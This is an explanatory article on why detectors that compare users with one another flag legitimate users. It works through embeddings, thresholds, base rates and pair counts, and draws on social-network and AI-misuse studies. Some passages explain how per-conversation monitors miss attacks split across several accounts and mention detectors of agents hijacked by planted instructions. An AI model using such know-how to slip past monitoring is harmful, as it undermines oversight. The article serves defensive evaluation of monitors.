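# False alarms in attack detectors that compare users with one another

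## How these detectors work and why ordinary users are grouped with attackers

A cross-user detector is software that judges an account or a single request partly by comparing it with those of other users. Academic researchers and companies that sell access to AI models build these detectors to find campaigns, which are coordinated efforts by a single attacker using several accounts. Comparing users can expose campaigns that checking each account separately would miss. It also flags people who have ordinary reasons to make similar requests, such as security researchers, customer-support teams and students with a deadline.

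### Why providers compare users

Most safeguards on a language model, the kind of system behind ChatGPT and Claude, judge whether a single request or conversation is harmful. They work poorly when an attacker gives each account only a small part of a task, because each part can look like an ordinary question. In *Benchmarking Mitigations Against Covert Misuse*, Brown, Sabbaghi and colleagues (2025) measured the difference with Llama-Guard-3-8B, a small model that labels prompts as safe or unsafe. They used the AUC, the probability that a detector ranks a harmful prompt above a harmless one, where 0.5 is chance. The AUC was 0.71 for jailbreaks, which try to talk a model out of refusing, and 0.60 for prompts that each carried one harmless-looking piece of a larger harmful task. A larger model's AUC rose from 0.71 to 0.86 when it read each user's most suspicious prompts together.

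A user's history therefore helps only if the provider knows which user it belongs to. Brown and colleagues assumed that each user has a stable account, but an attacker can open new ones. *The Limits of Query Monitoring against Distributed Model Extraction* (Khilar, 2026) cites a case that the AI company Anthropic made public in September 2026, in which an operation forwarded almost 300,000 of its own customers' requests through 5,380 accounts in ten days. That is about six requests per account per day, which a light user might send, so no limit on per-account volume would have singled these accounts out.

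A second study, *Stateful Online Monitoring Catches Distributed Agent Attacks* (Brown, Bhargav and colleagues, 2026), looked at AI agents, which are models that carry out tasks by running programs. At modest false-alarm rates, a monitor that read one conversation at a time caught essentially every attack contained in a single conversation, but only about 20% of those spread across several accounts.

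### What a detector compares

Detectors compare users in three ways: by how similar their requests are, by whether their behaviour changes together, and by evidence outside the requests that links their accounts. Many designs combine these methods.

To compare requests, a detector first turns each one into an embedding, a list of numbers chosen so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. The lists for "My card was declined" and "Why won't my card work?" are close together, and the list for a bread recipe request is far from both. A similarity score measures how close two lists are. A common choice is the dot product, which is calculated by multiplying the two lists number by number and adding up the results. If every list has length one, meaning that the squares of its numbers add up to one, the dot product equals the cosine of the angle between the lists. It is then 1 for lists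 that point the same way, 0 for lists at right angles and −1 for lists that point in opposite directions.

A cluster is a set of requests or accounts that a detector has grouped because they are similar, for example four hundred conversations about overdraft fees. *Clio* (2024) describes how Anthropic groups conversations with Claude this way. The tool embeds a short description of each conversation, such as its topic, and then applies k-means clustering, in which the analyst chooses the number of clusters and each conversation goes into the one with the nearest centre. Brown and colleagues needed a faster method for live traffic. Their monitor compares each new request with the centres of the existing clusters and adds it to the nearest one if the dot product is high enough; otherwise it starts a new cluster. The choice of method matters for ordinary users because k-means puts every conversation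 in some cluster, however poor the fit, whereas the live monitor can leave an unusual request by itself.

A threshold is the score above which a detector flags a request, an account or a group. With a threshold of 0.90, an account that scores 0.93 goes to a reviewer and one that scores 0.88 does not. A detector may have several thresholds. The agent monitor has one for joining a cluster and another for the cluster's total suspicion, which is the sum of the scores of its most suspicious entries. Several moderate scores can therefore trigger an alarm together that none would trigger alone. Developers usually set thresholds by calibration, using past traffic to choose a value that gives the intended share of false alarms.

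A detector can look for accounts whose behaviour changes together even if no two requests match. Khilar summarises each account's queries over a week, subtracts a baseline of ordinary traffic from the preceding four weeks, and searches for accounts that depart from it in the same direction. If one account switches from cooking to algebra, the user probably has homework, but fifty accounts making that switch in the same week are more striking, even if they ask fifty different questions. *Uncovering Coordinated Networks on Social Media* (2020) had already used a similar approach, building networks from the similarities between social media accounts and looking for clusters in them, because a malicious group may look innocuous when its accounts are examined one at a time.

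Linkage is evidence, other than the content of requests, that ties accounts together, such as a shared address, payment method or device. Providers try linkage first, according to Khilar, but a determined attacker can remove these traces. *TwinGate* (Sun, Li and colleagues, 2026) is designed for the worst case, in which the detector has only the content of requests and no reliable information about who sent them.

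### The rates that describe a detector

Four rates describe how well a detector works, and an invented example can illustrate them. In one week, a provider has 1,000 accounts, 20 of which belong to attackers. A detector flags 30 accounts, and 15 of those belong to attackers.

| Rate | Meaning | In the invented week |
|---|---|---|
| Base rate | Share of all cases that are attacks, before any detector is applied | 20 of 1,000 accounts, or 2% |
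| Recall | Share of attacks that the detector catches | 15 of 20 attackers' accounts, or 75% |
| False-alarm rate | Share of legitimate cases that the detector flags | 15 of 980 legitimate accounts, or about 1.5% |
| Precision | Share of flagged cases that are attacks | 15 of 30 flagged accounts, or 50% |

Half of the flagged accounts are innocent, even with a false-alarm rate of only 1.5%. If recall and the false-alarm rate stay the same, that share grows as attacks become rarer.

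The invented week's figures are counts of accounts, but published studies count other things, so their percentages can't be compared directly. Brown and colleagues treat a campaign as caught when the monitor refuses at least one of its harmful requests, and their false-alarm rate is the share of benign conversations in which it refuses something. Khilar counts weeks, and aims for a false alarm in at most 1% of the weeks that contain no campaign. A 1% rate per week means about one false alarm every two years, while a 1% rate per conversation means ten thousand refusals on a service with a million conversations.

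### A phisher and a bank's support desk

Consider two people who ask a chatbot for help with a message about a locked bank account. One is a phisher, who sends messages that pose as a bank's in order to collect passwords. The other works on the bank's support desk and writes to customers whose accounts really are locked. Suppose that an embedding had only two numbers, the first standing for topic and the second for purpose. The phisher's request is (0.95, 0.31) and the support agent's is (0.95, −0.31). The topics are identical and the purposes opposite. Their similarity is

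0.95 × 0.95 + 0.31 × (−0.31) = 0.9025 − 0.0961 ≈ 0.81.

The detector puts the two requests in one cluster at a grouping threshold of 0.75, because the topic adds 0.90 to the score and their conflicting purposes subtract only 0.10.

Raising the threshold does not fix the problem in this example. Suppose the phisher sends a second request from another account, on a different matter but for the same purpose, with the numbers (0.48, 0.88). Its similarity to the phisher's first request is about 0.73. The threshold would have to be 0.73 or lower to group these two requests but above 0.81 to leave out the support agent, so no value does both. At 0.75, the detector still groups the support agent with the phisher and misses the phisher's second account.

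A different measure of similarity would help. If the detector divided every topic number by five before comparing directions, the phisher and the support agent would score about −0.45 and the phisher's two requests about 0.90. Sun and colleagues do something similar by training an encoder, the model that produces the embeddings, to place requests that serve one malicious aim close together even when their topics differ. They warn that such an encoder may also group benign users who are merely discussing related topics. To limit grouping by shared topic, they run a second encoder, which the training does not alter, alongside the first. On their test data, the system recognised more than 76% of malicious aims at a false-alarm rate below 0.2%.

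A real embedding has hundreds of numbers, none of which is labeled "purpose", and how much they reflect purpose depends on the wording. *Text Corpora as Concept Fields* (2026) reports a similarity of 0.96 between two long sentences about grant funding that differed only in whether funding "may" or "may very well" be available. After the researchers negated one of the sentences, the similarity was 0.98. One reason may be that the usual definition of semantic similarity is based mainly on topic and leaves out negation, as *Semantic Adapter for Universal Text Embeddings* (2025) points out.

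Embeddings may still capture meaning. *Similarity Gates Approve Reversals* (2026) traces much of the trouble to the way people write. To reverse a sentence's meaning, a writer usually inserts or swaps a word and keeps the rest, but to restate it faithfully, a writer often starts from scratch. In natural writing, a reversal and its original shared about 72% of their combined vocabulary, while a faithful restatement and its original shared about 6%. A score that responds to shared words will therefore rank reversals as the closer match. In one small set, with eight cases of each kind, it ranked every case the wrong way round. At the bank, the support agent and the phisher look alike because they use nearly the same words about locked accounts, while an attacker who words each request differently may look like several unrelated users.

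Even the toy example makes detection too easy, since it assumes that purpose leaves some trace in the text. If the phisher and the support agent type the same sentence, their embeddings are identical and the similarity is 1. *Let Them Down Easy!* (2025) pairs questions with two possible askers. For example, a question about high-return investment strategies could come from a financial adviser preparing a seminar or from someone planning a Ponzi scheme. Human readers also struggle with such requests. In a user study in *LLMs are Vulnerable to Malicious Requests with Indistinguishable Intent* (2026), 34.7% of the answers on an ambiguous request related to cyberattacks leaned towards refusal and 42.1% were neutral or unsure. A fair test of a detector therefore needs matched controls, which are legitimate requests for the same help an attacker needs.

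### Ordinary reasons to look alike

Benign coordination is similarity among legitimate users that comes from shared tasks, deadlines, templates or tools. According to Khilar, it is common enough that a detector can pick out an attack campaign only when no group of legitimate users looks equally unusual that week.

The most obvious reason ordinary users are grouped with attackers is that they share a task. When someone publishes a flaw in widely used software, a security researcher at a hospital wants to know whether the hospital's servers are exposed. Her peers elsewhere ask the same questions that week, and so do attackers who hope to exploit the flaw. *Defensive Refusal Bias* (2026) examined 2,390 prompts from a sanctioned competition in which student teams defend live systems against professional attackers, and found that models systematically refused legitimate defensive requests that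 contained security terms. *Cyber-Capable AI Agents* (2026) recounts that after an attack on its systems, Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, reported that commercial models blocked its analysis of the evidence. Its staff switched to a model they could run on their own machines. Neither case involved comparing users, but a detector that adds up suspicion within a cluster starts from the same kind of suspicion scores. If a dozen security researchers ask moderately suspicious questions, their scores can add up to a false alarm.

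Templates produce an even closer match. Each agent on the bank's support desk pastes the same company prompt into the chatbot and changes only the customer's details, so hundreds of requests from several accounts are almost identical. A provider cannot simply ignore templates, because they also help identify attackers. Khilar reports that Anthropic linked more than 3,500 accounts in one campaign because they all used the same fixed prompt.

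Shared deadlines can also make ordinary users look coordinated. When hundreds of students start a problem set the night before it is due, they send the chatbot the same exercises within the same few hours. This resembles an organised shift to a detector that looks for accounts that change together, even though no one organised it. In earlier research on social networks, *On the Detection of Disinformation Campaign Activity with Network Analysis* (2020) found false alarms when many people online were reacting to the same real-world event.

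An engineer whose company is choosing which model to buy might write an evaluation script, which gives the model a standard set of test questions and scores the answers, and run it from ten accounts to finish sooner. Distillation, the training of one model on the answers of another, also involves sending a model large sets of prepared questions, and providers forbid covert distillation meant to copy their models. Khilar found that benign groups running a set of mathematics problems from three or ten accounts triggered one of his detectors about as often as distillation did.

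Shared networks cause errors in linkage rather than in the comparison of requests. Mobile operators have fewer public internet addresses than customers, so a nurse in Lagos who goes online through her phone may share one with thousands of strangers, probably without knowing it. In *One IP address, many users*, Giotsas and Fayed studied such addresses at Cloudflare, a company that carries and filters traffic for other websites. The median share of requests that Cloudflare's software labelled as automated was nearly the same for shared addresses (4.8%) as for others (4.7%), and the mean was lower (7% against 13.1%). Cloudflare's customers nonetheless restricted the shared addresses three times as often. These restrictions mostly affect poorer regions, because providers in Africa and South Asia have the fewest addresses per user.

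Several of these sources can apply to the same users. The bank's support agents share a template, an office network, and an employer who pays for all their accounts, and they all get busy at the same time whenever the bank's card system fails. Even a detector that raises an alarm only when several signals agree would therefore flag them.

### Two different errors

A detector can wrongly flag the support desk in two ways, which call for different remedies. It can group a support agent with the phisher, although the two have never worked together. A better embedding or threshold may separate them. It can also group the support agents with one another and flag the whole group. This grouping is correct, because the agents work together from a common script, and a more accurate measure of coordination would only increase the detector's confidence in it. The error is in inferring an attack from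 coordination. Both errors count the same way in the false-alarm rate, so the rate alone does not show which of them a detector is making.

The second error can be seen clearly on social networks. *The Spread of Propaganda by Coordinated Communities on Social Media* (2021) found an extreme degree of coordination in a community of protesting activists. Another community had the second-lowest degree of coordination, but the researchers judged its intent to be malicious because coordination and propaganda rose together among its users. A detector that ranked the communities by coordination alone would have placed the activists well above this community.

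Colleagues at one firm are in the same position as the activists. In April 2026 Anthropic suspended more than 60 accounts of Belo, a Latin American payments company, and restored them more than 15 hours after the company's technology chief complained in public. He wrote that the suspension was apparently a false positive, according to Mint's *Fintech CTO slams Anthropic over mass Claude suspensions*. The suspension notice did not specify the signals behind it, so it is unknown whether a comparison between accounts contributed. If one did, it was correct to group the accounts, since they all belonged to the same company.

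To avoid the second error, a provider needs evidence of users' purpose, and similarity between users does not supply it. The provider can ask users what they are doing, but a phisher can also claim to work for a bank. *Cyber-Capable AI Agents* says that in security work, a stated authorisation can help to sort cases but does not independently prove the requester's role.

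## How thresholds and base rates decide how many legitimate users are flagged

A provider can rarely confirm what a user intends, so it flags users whose scores exceed a chosen threshold. Lowering the threshold catches more attackers but also flags more legitimate users. Recall and the false-alarm rate are both 100% if the detector flags everyone and both 0% if it flags no one. Between those extremes, the number of legitimate users flagged for each attacker caught depends heavily on the base rate.

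### One detector at five thresholds

In an invented example used throughout the rest of this section, a service has 1,000,000 accounts, 100 of which belong to attackers. Its detector flags 85% of attackers' accounts (its recall) and 2% of legitimate users' accounts (its false-alarm rate). It therefore flags 85 attackers and 19,998 of the 999,900 legitimate users, so only about 0.4% of the flagged accounts belong to attackers.

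The general formula for precision, with B for the base rate, R for recall and F for the false-alarm rate, is

precision = (B × R) / (B × R + (1 − B) × F).

The numerator is the share of all accounts that are flagged and belong to attackers. The denominator adds the share that are flagged and belong to legitimate users. In the example, this gives 0.000085 / (0.000085 + 0.019998) ≈ 0.0042.

For half the flags to be right, the detector must flag as many attackers as legitimate users. If recall stays at 85%, the false-alarm rate must fall from 2% to about 0.0085%, or about one in 12,000 legitimate users.

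Raising the threshold alone cannot achieve this, because it also lowers recall. The table shows how far recall falls if attackers' scores and legitimate users' scores each follow a bell curve of the same width, placed so that the current threshold gives the rates above.

| False-alarm rate | Recall | Legitimate users flagged | Attackers flagged | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16% | 98% | about 159,000 | 98 | 0.06% |
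| 2% (current threshold) | 85% | 19,998 | 85 | 0.4% |
| 0.29% | 63% | about 2,900 | 63 | 2.1% |
| 0.1% | 50% | about 1,000 | 50 | 4.8% |
| 0.0013% | 13% | about 13 | 13 | 50% |

Raising the threshold until half the flags are correct means missing 87 of the 100 attackers. Real scores would give different figures, since they seldom follow bell curves so far from the average. But at this base rate, a provider that wants both high recall and high precision needs a detector that better separates attackers from legitimate users, because changing this one's threshold can't achieve both.

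### The base-rate fallacy

The base-rate fallacy is judging an alarm by the accuracy of the test while ignoring how rare the thing it tests for is. Axelsson (2000), in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*, applied the idea to software that looks for break-ins on computer networks. The paper's example is a small network with two break-ins a day among 100,000 recorded events. Even if the software caught both break-ins, for two thirds of its alarms to be right it could raise a false alarm on only about one in 100,000 harmless events. At a rate of one in 1,000, it would raise about 100 false alarms a day, and only 2% of its alarms would be right.

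Recall affected precision much less. With a false-alarm rate of one in 100,000, lowering recall from 100% to 70% reduced precision only from 66% to 58%. Axelsson concluded that the limiting factor is how well a detector suppresses false alarms, and found that several published detectors had false-alarm rates ten to a thousand times too high. Even a precision of 50% might be too low in practice, because studies of operators in power stations and paper mills suggested that most people would have stopped trusting the alarms at that level.

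Tuzhykov (2026), in *SITO*, tested a commercial service that screens messages for six kinds of harm, including fraud and bullying, and the results show the same effect. About half of the test messages were harmful. On English messages about social engineering (manipulating people into giving up money or access), the service had a recall of 92.5% and a false-alarm rate of 4.3%, and 95.7% of its flags were right. If only 1% of messages were harmful and both rates stayed the same, about 18% of its flags would be right. At that base rate, the share would range from 18% to 36% across the three categories that had any false alarms.

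In the other three categories the service flagged no harmless English messages, but each category had fewer than 120, too few to rule out a false-alarm rate of 3.2%. At that rate, only one flag in five would be correct. The harmless messages were also deliberately difficult, such as a bank's genuine warning about fraud, so ordinary traffic would probably produce fewer false alarms. The test texts were synthetic, and a company engaged by the service's vendor commissioned and paid for the study. The service judges messages one at a time, but the formula also applies to a cross-user detector. At the invented example's base rate of 0.01%, the social-engineering figures would give a precision of about 0.2%.

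The false-alarm rate depends on who the legitimate users are. *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents* (Abbasi, Núñez and Shahraki, 2026) examines software that searches activity logs for AI agents that have followed an attacker's planted instructions. One detector had an AUC of 0.879, but when 2% of sessions were attacks, only 7.6% of its alerts were correct. That figure ranged from 3.9% to 11.7% as the share of harmless sessions that resembled attacks varied, with everything else held fixed. A week in which many students share a deadline could have a similar effect on a detector that compares users with one another. A threshold calibrated on past traffic gives the intended false-alarm rate only while the traffic stays similar.

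Published evaluations seldom show how thresholds and base rates affect the number of legitimate users flagged. In the eleven that Abbasi and colleagues examined, attacks or anomalies made up between 16% and 86% of the test cases, and none of the evaluations varied that share. A single summary score can also hide the problem. *OrgForge-IT* (2026) tests how well language models spot employees who misuse their access. It reports two models with the same F1 score of 0.80 (F1 combines precision and recall), but one referred three people for investigation and the other forty-one.

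### Pairs grow faster than users

A detector that compares users with one another has more chances to raise a false alarm than one that judges them one at a time, because there are far more pairs than users. A service with n accounts has n × (n − 1) / 2 pairs, so doubling the accounts roughly quadruples the pairs. A million accounts make about 500 billion pairs. Even if two unrelated accounts match by chance once in a billion comparisons, the detector finds about 500 false pairs.

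Suppose the 100 attackers in the invented example run ten campaigns of ten accounts each. Each campaign contains 45 pairs of accounts, for a total of 450 real pairs. Even if the detector finds them all, more than half of its matches are coincidences, although its error rate would look negligible in most other settings.

Forensic scientists have faced this problem with DNA. A search of Arizona's database of 65,493 DNA profiles found two people whose profiles matched at nine of the thirteen places compared. The match surprised some people because the estimated probability of that nine-place profile was 1 in 754 million. Weir (2007), in *The rarity of DNA profiles*, pointed out that the database contains more than two billion pairs. If all pairs were independent, the chance of at least one such match would be about 94%. Relatives and people with shared ancestry match even more often. Similarly,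 chatbot users who share a template with colleagues match more often than unrelated users, so a one-in-a-billion estimate based on unrelated accounts would be far too low for them.

False matches are much less of a problem when a provider starts from an account it already knows to be an attacker's. Lappo and Rosenberg (2024), in *Solving the Arizona search problem by imputation*, compare the two tasks to birthdays. A group is much more likely to contain two people who share a birthday than someone who shares a particular person's birthday. In the invented service, comparing one known attacker with everyone else takes about a million comparisons. At one chance match per billion comparisons, the expected number of false matches is 0.001, instead of 500 when all users are compared with one another.

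A small test can miss the false matches that appear at full scale because it compares far fewer pairs. A trial with 1,000 accounts has about half a million pairs and, at this rate, would almost certainly show no chance matches. *Estimating the Performance of Entity Resolution Algorithms* (Binette, York and colleagues, 2022) demonstrated the effect on software that works out which records in a database refer to the same person. In its experiment, 52% of the pairs the software linked really belonged together, but the usual way of estimating this figure from small samples usually gave an answer close to 100% and never below 80%. A provider that tests a detector on a sample therefore has to adjust the result for the size of the full service.

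Some detectors make fewer comparisons. The live agent monitor, for example, compares each request only with the centres of existing clusters, but the opportunities for a chance match still increase with the number of clusters.

### Errors that arrive in groups

The second difficulty comes from acting on clusters. If a detector matches account A with B and B with C, it may put all three in one cluster without comparing A with C. A single false match can then join two large groups.

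*Entity Resolution in Practice* (Pavani, Aluri and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a restaurant database in which one record contains only a name, "Sakura Sushi". It matches restaurants of that name in Portland and Seattle because nothing in it contradicts either, and the software merges the two restaurants into one. On a set of five million records, following such chains of matches cut the share of correct links from 50% to 0.1%. The problem can grow with the data. *Performance Bounds for Pairwise Entity Resolution* (2015) describes software that was almost perfect on a small test set but, in an extreme case, merged everything into a single entity as the researchers added records.

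A new account that has sent one short question about a locked bank card could link the phisher's accounts to the bank's support desk in the same way. Pavani and colleagues reduced this problem by directly comparing up to three typical members from each of two groups, and not merging the groups if any pair failed to match. On the five million records, this brought the share of correct links back to 50%. This check would help a support desk less if the detector had flagged the desk as a group by itself.

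The same false-alarm rate can affect people differently when errors are grouped. The 19,998 legitimate users flagged in the invented example could be unconnected individuals or 400 teams of about 50, and the rate would be 2% either way. Someone blocked alone can perhaps ask a colleague to send an urgent request, which isn't possible when the whole team is blocked, as at Belo.

Legitimate accounts that are flagged together also make the false-alarm rate harder to measure. Suppose a provider tests its detector on 1,000 legitimate accounts and gets no false alarms. If the accounts are independent, the provider can rule out a false-alarm rate above 0.3% with 95% confidence. If they belong to 20 teams and the detector always flags a whole team or none of it, the provider has only 20 independent observations and can rule out only rates above about 14% with the same confidence.

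### When blocking is worth its cost

*Intrusion-Detection Policies for IT Security Breaches* describes the dilemma that low precision creates. If few users are hackers, acting on every alarm is costly, but ignoring the alarms makes the detector useless. A provider can choose a response only by deciding how bad it is to act on a false alarm and how bad it is to miss an attack.

Elkan (2001), in *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning*, gives a rule for this. Let p be the probability that a flagged account belongs to an attacker, C_false the cost of blocking a legitimate user and C_miss the cost of leaving an attacker alone. If correct decisions cost nothing, blocking has an expected cost of (1 − p) × C_false, and not blocking has an expected cost of p × C_miss. Blocking is cheaper when

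(1 − p) × C_false < p × C_miss, which means p > C_false / (C_false + C_miss).

If a missed attack is 99 times as harmful as a wrong block, the provider should block any account with more than a 1% chance of belonging to an attacker. Blocking someone who is probably innocent can therefore be rational. Elkan makes the same point about a bank refusing a large card payment that is most likely legitimate.

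In the invented example, the detector flags 19,998 legitimate users and 85 attackers, or about 235 legitimate users for each attacker. Blocking everyone flagged is therefore better than blocking no one only if missing one attacker does more harm than wrongly blocking about 235 legitimate users.

This figure is an average over all flagged accounts, so it's the wrong one for choosing the threshold. Accounts with very high scores are much more likely to belong to attackers than accounts just above the threshold. Simoiu, Corbett-Davies and Goel (2016), in *The Problem of Infra-marginality in Outcome Tests for Discrimination*, illustrate the difference with police searches. If every driver has either a 1% or a 75% chance of carrying contraband, officers who search anyone with at least a 10% chance will find contraband in 75% of their searches. You can't work out the 10% threshold from that success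 rate.

With the bell curves behind the table, lowering the false-alarm rate from 2% to 0.29% spares about 17,100 legitimate users and misses 22 more attackers, or nearly 780 users spared for each additional attacker missed. Among users who score exactly at the current threshold, there are about 2,080 legitimate users for each attacker. If a provider considers a missed attacker 235 times as bad as a wrong block, blocking everyone the detector now flags is no better than blocking no one, since either choice does as much harm as about 23,500 wrong blocks. Using the threshold in the table's 0.29% row would reduce that harm to the equivalent of about 11,600 wrong blocks, the lowest that any threshold can achieve in this example.

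The rule depends on costs that are hard to estimate. They vary from case to case, since a wrong block may lose a hobbyist an evening and a payments company a day's business. They also may not be additive, since 50 blocks within one team can do more harm than 50 scattered ones. Elkan also warns against measuring costs from different baselines, and finds this mistake in a published table of costs for bank loans. The table counts the profit lost by refusing a good customer as a cost but assigns no cost to refusing a bad one, although the bank's cash position is the same after either refusal. A provider would make a similar mistake if it counted the subscription it loses by blocking a legitimate user but not the one it loses by blocking a phisher.

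A more basic objection is that different people bear the losses. The support agent loses working time and the bank's customers wait longer, while the victims of a missed phisher may never have used the chatbot. The provider chooses the threshold but bears only part of either loss. It will block too many people if it ignores its users' losses and too few if it ignores the victims'. Counting everyone's losses would correct this bias but would not settle whether it is fair to make some people bear losses to protect others.

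These objections are reasons not to trust a precise ratio, but any threshold implies one, even if nobody has written it down. A provider that blocks everyone above the current threshold in the example is acting as though one missed attacker were about 2,080 times as bad as one wrong block. A milder response than blocking would reduce C_false and justify a lower threshold.

### Requests, conversations, accounts and weeks

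These calculations all count accounts, but other studies use other units. Axelsson raised the "unit of analysis problem", the question of how much data a detector must examine before one can say it has caught or missed an attack.

Suppose a detector wrongly flags one legitimate request in 1,000, and that its errors are independent. Someone who sends ten requests a month has a 1% chance of at least one false alarm that month, while a support agent who sends 1,000 has a 63% chance. *Let Them Steal* (2026), which proposes a trap for people who try to copy a model by questioning it, addresses this by also measuring false alarms per session. At one threshold, the trap triggered wrongly in 1.3% of simulated legitimate sessions of 50 requests each. If errors were independent, that would correspond to about 0.026% of requests, so the false alarm rate would be about fifty times higher per session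 than per request.

Even this conversion is unreliable for real users, because one person's requests tend to resemble one another. An agent who pastes the same template all day may trigger the detector almost every time or not at all. Weekly rates are even harder to convert, because a false alarm in 1% of weeks might affect three accounts or three thousand, depending on the size of the group the detector flags.

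Recall also depends on whether a study counts requests or campaigns. If a detector catches 5% of harmful requests, and the catches are independent, it has a 92% chance of catching at least one request in a campaign of 50. A study that counts a campaign as caught after a single refusal would report a recall of 92%, even though 95% of the harmful requests got through.

The base rate can differ even more. In the invented service, attackers hold 0.01% of the accounts. If each attacker sends 1,000 requests and each legitimate user sends ten, attackers send about 1% of the requests, so the base rate for requests is about a hundred times the base rate for accounts. The precision formula works only if all three rates use the same unit. Combining the 1% base rate for requests with the recall and false-alarm rate for accounts would give a precision of about 30%, when the true figure for accounts is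 0.4%.

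## Detecting accounts that act in step on social networks and in chatbot logs

By 2013, Facebook was comparing users with one another to find accounts that did the same things at about the same times. Its engineers published two systems for doing this, which are still among the few with reported results from a live service.

### Facebook's search for bought Likes

*CopyCatch* (Beutel, Xu and colleagues, 2013) describes how Facebook found fraudulent Likes on Pages, the profiles that organisations use to reach their fans. An account can like a Page only once, so anyone who sells Likes needs many accounts. Accounts are hard to obtain, so sellers use the same ones for many customers.

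CopyCatch flags a group if at least n accounts have all liked the same m Pages and, for each Page, did so within one time window. The real settings are secret, but the paper illustrates them with 20 accounts, five Pages and a window of one week. With those settings, 25 friends who like a new café's Page in the same week aren't flagged unless at least 20 of them also like the same four other Pages, each within a single week. The five weeks can be months apart, so someone selling likes can't avoid detection by pausing between customers. In practice, CopyCatch also accepts near matches, in which each account liked most of the Pages within the window.

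Checking every possible group would take far too long, so the system starts from a random Like and collects other accounts that liked the same Page around the same time. It then looks for other Pages that many of these accounts liked together, adjusts the time windows, drops accounts that no longer fit, and repeats. It can do this from thousands of starting points in parallel, and the researchers ran it on up to 10.4 billion Likes.

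To check precision, the researchers investigated 22 randomly chosen clusters by hand and traced every one to deceit. The sample is small. Even if about 13% of all clusters were innocent, about one in 20 samples of this size would contain no innocent clusters. They say false alarms were very rare because any one person likes so few of the millions of Pages.

Only five of the 22 clusters came from fake accounts. The others came from malware, stolen passwords and, in one case, social engineering, so most of the accounts probably belonged to real people who did not know about the Likes. The system identified the Likes correctly, but Facebook also penalized the attackers' victims when it removed some of the flagged users' recent Likes and stopped them from liking Pages for a month.

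### Actions that users repeat

Cao, Yang and colleagues (2014), in *Uncovering Large Groups of Active Malicious Accounts in Online Social Networks*, extended the idea to actions that people repeat, such as logging in or uploading photos. Their system, SynchroTrap, records each action as an account, a time and an object, such as a Page or an internet address. Two accounts' actions match if they involve the same object and happen within, say, an hour of each other. The similarity of two accounts is

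matched actions / (actions of the first + actions of the second − matched actions).

Suppose two accounts each log in 20 times in a week from one address, and 15 of the logins match. Their similarity is 15 / (20 + 20 − 15) = 0.6. Two strangers who use the same café's wifi just as often, but have only two matching logins, score 2 / 38, or about 0.05, so a shared address is not enough to link them.

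SynchroTrap links every pair of accounts whose similarity exceeds a threshold and treats all connected accounts as one cluster. This allows chains of matches like those that merged unrelated restaurants in the previous section. As a safeguard, Facebook discarded clusters of fewer than 200 accounts, because its security team had found that almost all the accounts in larger clusters were malicious. As a result, the system ignored smaller campaigns.

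In August 2013 it found 1,156 campaigns:

| Action | Campaigns | Accounts | Precision (accounts) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Liking Pages | 201 | 730,000 | 99.0% |
| Following on Instagram | 531 | 589,000 | 99.7% |
| Installing apps | 74 | 164,000 | 100% |
| Uploading photos | 29 | 120,000 | 100% |
| Logging in | 321 | 564,000 | 100% |

If these precisions are right, SynchroTrap wrongly flagged about 9,000 accounts that month, or roughly one for every 65,000 of Facebook's daily users. Its recall is unknown because nobody had a full list of the attackers. Where Facebook could compare it with other detectors, those detectors had missed more than three quarters of the accounts it found.

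The precisions come from random samples that Facebook's security staff inspected, and Cao and colleagues do not give the sample sizes. The sample for app installation may have been tiny. The paper divides its accounts into 28.6% fake, 21.4% taken over by social engineering, 42.9% taken over by malware and 7.1% other. Fourteen accounts, split 4, 3, 6 and 1, would give these percentages, although larger samples could too. If there were only 14, even a perfect result would be compatible with a true precision of about 81%. The accounts counted as "malicious" also included hijacked ones, which made up nearly two thirds of this sample.

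Facebook limited the harm of false alarms by asking flagged users to pass a test such as a CAPTCHA and cancelling only the actions that matched the rest of the cluster. But some attackers could also pass the test. Depending on the action, SynchroTrap caught between 5% and 15% of the accounts twice.

### A test on politicians and academics

Neither Facebook study reports a test on people known to coordinate for legitimate reasons. Vargas, Emami and Traynor ran such a test on Twitter in *On the Detection of Disinformation Campaign Activity with Network Analysis*. They compared ten campaigns that Twitter had attributed to states with four legitimate communities: 527 accounts from the US Congress, 568 from the UK Parliament, 818 belonging to security researchers and 543 chosen at random. Earlier studies had mostly used random accounts for comparison, which makes the task easier because random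 people have little to coordinate about.

Their detector judges a whole community's activity over a day or a week. It builds six networks of accounts. One links accounts that retweet each other. Each of the other five links accounts that do one particular thing within a minute of each other: post the same text, retweet the same accounts, or use the same hashtag, mention or web link. The detector describes each network with seven numbers, such as how many accounts it contains and how many links each account has on average. A random forest, a set of decision trees that vote, then uses these 42 numbers to classify the activity.

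| Weekly test | Campaigns : legitimate communities | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Campaigns and communities seen in training | 5 : 15 | 98.5% | 98.2% |
| New campaigns and communities | 5 : 15 | 60.2% | 87.7% |
| New campaigns and communities, fewer campaigns | 2 : 18 | 28.3% | 71.5% |

The first row shows how well the detector recognises known groups. Providers usually need to find new ones, and precision dropped sharply on that task. Judging by the second and third rows, the detector flagged roughly 20% to 30% of legitimate activity. Making campaigns rarer would by itself have lowered precision to around 30%, so the third row mostly reflects the base rate. If only one community in 100 were a campaign, about 3% of the flags would be correct. The researchers concluded that the method needed further work before deployment.

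The researchers also examined the ten days on which the detector most often misjudged a legitimate community. Three of those days had an obvious explanation. Members of Congress were reacting to the 2019 State of the Union address and to the president's declaration of a national emergency, and British MPs were marking Remembrance Sunday. The other seven days had little coordinated activity, and the researchers could identify no event behind the errors. A list of known events would therefore have prevented only some of them.

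### Coordination, deception and harm

Coordination, deception and harm are separate properties. A group coordinates if its members arrange to act together, and deceives if it misleads others about who is acting. Members of Congress who post about the same speech are coordinating, or at least look as if they are, but they aren't pretending to be anyone else. *Coordinated Inauthentic Behavior and Information Spreading on Twitter* (2025) gives the example of one ill-intentioned person with a single fake account, who deceives without coordinating. A mob that harasses someone under its members' real names coordinates and does harm without deceiving anyone.

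Fans who agree to post a singer's hashtag at eight o'clock coordinate openly because a hashtag needs many posts at once to attract attention. Activists want officials to see how many people agree with them, and colleagues share their company's announcement on the morning it comes out. None of these groups has any reason to vary its timing or wording, unlike a campaign that wants its accounts to look like unconnected people.

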